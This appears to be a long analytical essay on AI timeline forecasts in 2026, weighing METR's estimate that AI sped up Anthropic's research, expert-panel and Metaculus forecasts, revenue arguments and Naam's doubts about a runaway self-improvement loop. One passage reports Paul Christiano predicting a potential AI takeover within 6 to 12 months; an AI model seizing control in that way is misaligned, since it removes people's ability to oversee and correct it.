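The group treated METR's estimate as exact when it filtered for 1.7x. METR had said that it would not be surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3. With the 80% guess, those rates correspond to AI-attributable accelerations of 1.2x and 2.6x. Runs near the bottom of that range were far more common in the August model than runs at 1.7x, so a forecaster who trusts the model should suspect that METR's figure is somewhat too high.

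The table illustrates this with invented numbers, apart from the 4% in the last row, which rounds up Kokotajlo's figure.

| Acceleration in the run | Share of runs before | Chance that METR would report 1.7x | Share of runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.2x | 70% | 5% | 29% |
| About 1.4x | 26% | 25% | 54% |
| 1.7x or more | 4% | 50% | 17% |

In this example, METR's estimate makes an acceleration of at least 1.7x four times as likely as before, but the true acceleration is still probably lower. By conditioning on 1.7x, the group left out the slower runs, which have most of the probability here.

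That correction relies on the August model to determine which accelerations are common. Because the model had just made a bad prediction, a forecaster should also trust it less. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance that the model's structure was roughly right, and thought a result like METR's had a 4% chance of occurring if so and a 20% chance otherwise. After the report, that 80% falls to 44%. If the filtered model then implies a 90% chance of SAR by the end of 2027, and everything else the forecaster knows implies 35%, weighting them by 44% and 56% gives a combined forecast of 59%. The authors may have reasoned similarly, since they didn't adopt the filtered model's median as their own.

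Filtering the runs can't correct errors in the model's structure. It keeps the runs whose inputs produced a high acceleration, for example because they assumed AI's research taste was already high. If the model leaves out the true cause, such as benchmarks coming to resemble the tasks Anthropic trains on, the remaining runs match the observation for the wrong reason, and their later course is a poor guide to what will happen.

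The two conditions are also hard to reconcile. METR's main graph has one bend, in October 2025, after which scores rise at a steady 1.9 times the old rate. If AI contributed 0.2 of the extra 0.9 in May and 0.7 in November, other causes must have contributed 0.7 in May and only 0.2 in November, fading almost exactly as fast as AI's contribution grew. This could have happened, since METR did think that other causes mattered more at first, and the unusually large Mythos model would be a natural candidate. Alternatively, total progress may now be faster than 1.9x, or AI's contribution may have grown less than the two figures imply.

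In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, replotted METR's graph to see what else would fit. A jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well, though dprkay agreed that METR had ruled out a jump with no change in rate. With the 80% guess, the 1.63x rate implies an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.5x and staff working about 2.8 times as fast.

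The unreleased models may also add less evidence than the same number of independent models would. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.6 to 1.7 points of theirs, a difference of about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Each pair probably shares the same initial training. If so, the two scores in a pair would tend to be high or low together, and a fitted line that treats them as independent will look more certain than it should.

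Ramez Naam objected to the kind of evidence and preferred data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He used little data from Anthropic, which had published less of this kind, so his figures don't contradict METR's. But they make it riskier to assume that a doubling on the AECI is a doubling in the skills SAR needs. On 20 November METR published another study, this time of public models, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

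### Should forecasters have known already?

Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but came months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for some time, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. He noted in his earlier post that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its document for Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report.

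There was plenty of other evidence. In April, Anthropic had published an estimate that its AECI scores were rising by 28.8 points a year, almost exactly METR's later figure. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) analysed the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic had reported. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and found under every standard economic model he tried that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make AI progress at least 1.3 times as fast. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and his assumption about code quality is a large one.

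Anthropic's public statements were less alarming than its private ones. Its August risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

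So Mowshowitz is largely right about the rate. A forecaster could have had a figure close to 1.9 in April, although it then rested on very few models and progress seemed to slow again in early summer. METR added evidence that the faster rate had lasted, and an outside judgement that AI was now the main cause. That judgement was not available in the spring, when Anthropic still attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Mowshowitz observed that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Because the finding surprised the people who made it, it is better evidence than a company's account of its own success, even though they can't show their reasons.

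He also objected that the AI Futures Project had gone too far. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it was only a serious possibility. He thought that past observations are noisy, and that small errors in estimating how fast an exponential accelerates lead to large errors in the predicted date.

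His two objections are consistent, because the more a forecaster expected a finding, the less it can raise their forecast. The new probability can be at most the old one divided by the chance they had given the finding. If someone had thought METR's result 70% likely and now puts 45% on SAR in 2027, they must have been at 31.5% or higher beforehand. For someone who had given the result a 4% chance, the bound sets no limit in practice, and they could move from 10% to 60% without contradiction.

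The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz disagree only modestly about 2027. If the AI Futures Project's "likely" means about 60% and Mowshowitz's figure is about 45%, their odds differ by a factor of 1.8. Doubts about the redacted attribution and the filtered model could easily explain that difference, and those doubts make a figure near Mowshowitz's easier to defend on the public evidence.

### Other revisions and Anthropic's reply

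Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, gave three days of talks about the situation after METR's report. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted very rapid progress soon, with a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This forecast is more alarming than a date for SAR, because takeover would normally come after AI can do the research. But "potential" could cover a wide range of probabilities, so his forecast can't be compared with the AI Futures Project's percentages. Mowshowitz also listed Patel among those whose timelines had shortened.

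Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasoned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR had seen no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

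She also thought that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The company meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its investor prospectus. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show which of them is right.

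Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered METR on the day of publication. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

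McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. A breakdown of the acceleration by cause over time would be the most useful addition for forecasters. If AI's share rose from month to month while the shares of other causes fell, that would support the 1.2x and 1.7x figures that the AI Futures Project used in its model. A new total for the AECI would mostly repeat what METR has already published.

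## Forecasters who moved little or moved later

Many people saw the same sales figures and models in 2026 and kept forecasting much later dates for AGI. Some had never shifted their views when general opinion swung. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* argued that AI had been getting a little more useful every month for years, without taking off or hitting a wall. Anyone who already believed that had little reason to change their forecast when a good model came out. Others accepted that AI was selling well but doubted that this had much to do with AGI.

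### An expert panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey answers from 20 April to 11 May, just after Anthropic's revenue run rate tripled in a quarter.

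The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

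The 2050 date is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by the 80% probability that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s.

Panelists were also predicting what other panelists would believe, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2038 to allow time for the others to agree. Questions about what other panelists will believe are easy to misreport. Critics found an error involving one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected it.

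These details explain only a little of the gap between the panel's forecast and that of the AI Futures Project, whose members gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI is the harder milestone in one respect, because it has to match top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The cost limit and the wait for agreement might add a few years to the panel's dates. The panel's forecast also allows for deliberate slowdowns, which the AI Futures Project assumes will not happen. The remaining gap is more than a decade, so the median expert must expect current trends to slow down or to stop well short of general ability.

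The median also does not show how widely opinions varied. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Panelists did raise one forecast, of how important AI would be by 2040. They rated this in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the general public's barely changed.

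### How the panel's short-term forecasts turned out

The panel also predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months left in the year takes 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months, which was METR's average since 2019. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already switched to doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. The median expert seems to have extended the long-run trend and given little weight to the faster trend since 2024.

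The longer forecast is harder to understand. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028. From 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the experts' forecast implies only 1.2 more doublings in at least three years, so each would take well over two years. The two medians may belong to different people, and some panelists may have doubted that METR could measure horizons that long. Otherwise, the experts' forecast requires progress to slow sharply in 2027.

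AI has also progressed faster in mathematics than the panel expected. In late 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions. If the chance were the same every year, that forecast would imply about a 6% chance in the first year. In September 2026, OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

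The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that Mythos was already within the range of the median forecasts with more than seven months of 2026 left. How much that should change the 2050 date for AGI depends on whether the panel misjudged the present level of AI or its rate of improvement. Correcting an error in the level would move the date only seven or eight months earlier, while doublings every four months instead of seven could move it years earlier.

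Mowshowitz would object most to how little probability the panel gives the early years. If its 20% chance by 2039 is spread evenly over the years, only about 1.5% falls in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz calls it a clear mistake not to give superintelligence in 2027 an "importantly non-zero chance". A forecaster could raise the probability for 2027 to meet that objection and still keep a median decades away.

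### Why the Metaculus date moved later

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, seems to be a clear case of forecasters moving their dates later. The median forecast for its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025. By late July 2026, the median had moved sixteen months later, to August 2028.

A median forecast date moves later as time passes without the event. In August 2025, users gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by January 2026, a 50% chance by April 2027 and a 75% chance by June 2030. Interpolating between these dates gives a 35% to 40% chance of arrival before late July 2026. Since the system had not arrived by then, removing that probability makes the old 68th to 70th percentile the new median, around the middle of 2029. The actual median was nine or ten months earlier. Users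 therefore expected the system sooner than their August 2025 forecast implied once adjusted for the time that had passed, even though their median date had moved later.

Metaculus's question about a more demanding "general AI" supports this. Its median moved earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026. If users had concluded that AI in general was slowing down, this date should have moved later too.

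The weaker milestone also depends on some unusual tests. A trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the requirements for a "unified system" and for playing Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. A company can sell a lot of coding help without showing that the same system can master an old video game. Good news about sales or programming therefore affects the forecast date less than the name "weak AGI" suggests, and the date is of little help in predicting when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive.

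### Whether revenue is evidence of general ability

In an online debate in May 2026, a sceptic argued that AI revenue should not persuade anyone that AGI is close, because narrow tools and companies in an investment bubble can also make a lot of money. The sceptic also objected to extending growth rates without a theory of what causes the growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, and six more years at that rate would take it to about 24 times the size of the world economy. An American sandwich chain growing 15% a year would also overtake the US economy in a few decades, but its growth isn't evidence that AGI is close.

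One participant answered that language models differ from sandwiches because they become more like AGI as they become more useful, and revenue tracks how useful they are. On this view, the trend only has to continue until revenue reaches a level that would be implausible without something close to AGI. Another participant tried to estimate that level using figures from a chatbot. If knowledge work is worth $35 trillion a year and customers pay about a sixth of what AI is worth to them, replacing all knowledge work would correspond to about $6 trillion of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about 2% of that in October, three and a half triplings away.

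A defender of the revenue argument also pointed out that a bubble is a more convincing explanation for share prices than for sales. People who pay for AI and use it every day are less likely to misjudge whether it helps them than investors are to misjudge the future.

The sceptic is right that revenue so far is consistent with AI being a narrow tool. Programmers' combined income is probably over a trillion dollars a year, so AI that never learned to do anything but code could still earn several times what the two companies earn now. But the sceptic is wrong to treat revenue as no evidence, because it makes a slow future in which AI disappoints its customers less likely. The table uses invented numbers for two people who both start out giving AGI soon a 10% chance. They agree that sales like those of 2026 had an 80% chance if AGI is near, 60% if AI is a narrow but lucrative tool, and 10% if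 it is a commercial disappointment.

| | AGI soon | Narrow but lucrative | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected weak sales, before | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected weak sales, after | 22% | 65% | 14% |
| Expected strong sales, before | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Expected strong sales, after | 14% | 84% | 2% |

If AI sells well, someone who expected it to sell badly should double their estimated probability of AGI, while someone who already expected strong sales should hardly change theirs. Both should still consider a narrow but lucrative tool the most likely explanation for the sales.

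The sceptic offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026, roughly the level the trend implied. At October's pace it will end the year near $101 billion, so the sceptic would win. But the sceptic had also cited a leaked company projection of about $150 billion in revenue for 2029 as a more sensible guide, and that projection now looks much too low. If the run rate keeps growing by $10 billion a month, it will pass $150 billion around the end of May 2027.

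### More code, but little more to show for it

Others kept later dates because AI's users did not seem to be getting much done with it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

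Adoption has also grown more slowly than sales. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, while the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. The two figures cover different customers, but they and Anthropic's customer data suggest that most of the sales growth came from existing users spending more.

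These findings matter a lot for forecasts of economic growth or jobs. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims that often go together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then rapidly transform the world. Surveys of ordinary firms are mainly evidence about the third. A company has an AC once it would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI, even if most other firms have not worked out how to profit from AI. The same is true of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

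A forecaster can therefore expect both slow economic change and an early AC. Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", an essay often cited against short timelines. But he adds that the essay's framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, which he thinks people should take seriously.

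The study of programmers is still somewhat relevant to AC. Low downloads may only mean that users have no time for more software, which would not hold back an AI company's research. But the gap between activity and releases suggests that programmers still have to decide what to build, check it and finish it, and researchers at AI companies have to do similar things. A forecaster could start from an uplift of as much as 2.8x based on coding activity, or 1.3x based on releases. Uplift minus one is six times as large when measured by activity, a difference of 2.6 doublings. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, the choice of measure changes the forecast date of AC by about 13 months. Neither figure is a good estimate for the anchor, because the programmers in the study were not staff at a leading AI company.

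### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI speeds up AI research and expects very fast progress, but he doubts that the speedup compounds. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simplified version of the idea, which is not Naam's own model, shows how AI can do more of the work without progress running away. Suppose that each gain in AI's ability leads to a further gain *g* times as large, because better AI helps with the research. The further gain leads to another, and so on. Adding them all up gives:

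*speed of progress = 1 ÷ (1 − g)*

The loop sustains itself only when *g* reaches 1. If it would need to be five to ten times stronger to do so, *g* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.11 to 1.25. That speedup levels off unless *g* keeps rising.

Naam's evidence comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI recorded how often its models completed research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to those of earlier months. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own. People were handing over more of the work, but they still had to set the direction and step in when AI went wrong.

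Naam compares the 15-minute horizon on OpenAI's research tasks with benchmark results. A rule of thumb from Epoch AI says that METR's time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This would give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, 16 times as long as the 15 minutes. *AI 2027* implied roughly 11 hours for July, 44 times as long as the 15 minutes. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

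If the time horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 16 equals 16 months of progress and a factor of 44 equals about 22 months. But a constant gap between benchmark tasks and real work need not delay a forecast. Kokotajlo's requirement of a one-year horizon for AC refers to tasks like METR's, and he can set it that high because real work is harder. A growing gap would be a bigger problem, because extra hours on the benchmark would represent less and less real ability.

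In November, Naam argued from the companies' own data that the gap was growing. But the success rate in those data could stay flat even as the models improve, because staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length. Research staff also choose when to step in, and an impatient researcher may help with a task that the AI would eventually have finished.

The economist Noah Smith, in his Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists among Naam's arguments that the rate of AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. The strongest evidence against Naam is METR's November estimate, which implies that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simplified formula, a 1.7x speedup requires a *g* of about 0.42, which is at least twice what Naam's calculation allows but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop requires.

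The two may also describe different months. The AI Futures Project assumed an acceleration of 1.2x for May, which corresponds to a *g* of about 0.17, within Naam's range. Naam could have been roughly right about the first half of the year and out of date by November. METR found that AI's contribution had been growing over time, according to the Indian Express. If *g* keeps rising, each equal increase will add more speed than the last. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the speed of progress from 1.7x to 2.5x, and going from 0.6 to 0.8 raises it to 5x.

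The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas give a different reason to doubt runaway AI progress. According to Smith's summary, they accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, companies need fast-growing revenue or investment just to maintain the present pace, and slower sales in the autumn of 2026 are a reason to move forecast dates somewhat later.

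Running more copies of the same AI may not get around this. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents solve many problems faster but do little to help solve harder ones. He admits that there is little experimental data, and that the answer may depend on how well research problems divide into parts.

Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite, using mathematics as his example. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can check results and AI can practise thousands of times. That is true of making a training program run faster, where a computer can time the result, but less true of choosing which large experiment gets several weeks on scarce chips, since the company may be able to run it only once. SAR needs both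 skills, so rapid progress in mathematics is better evidence for an early AC than for an early SAR.
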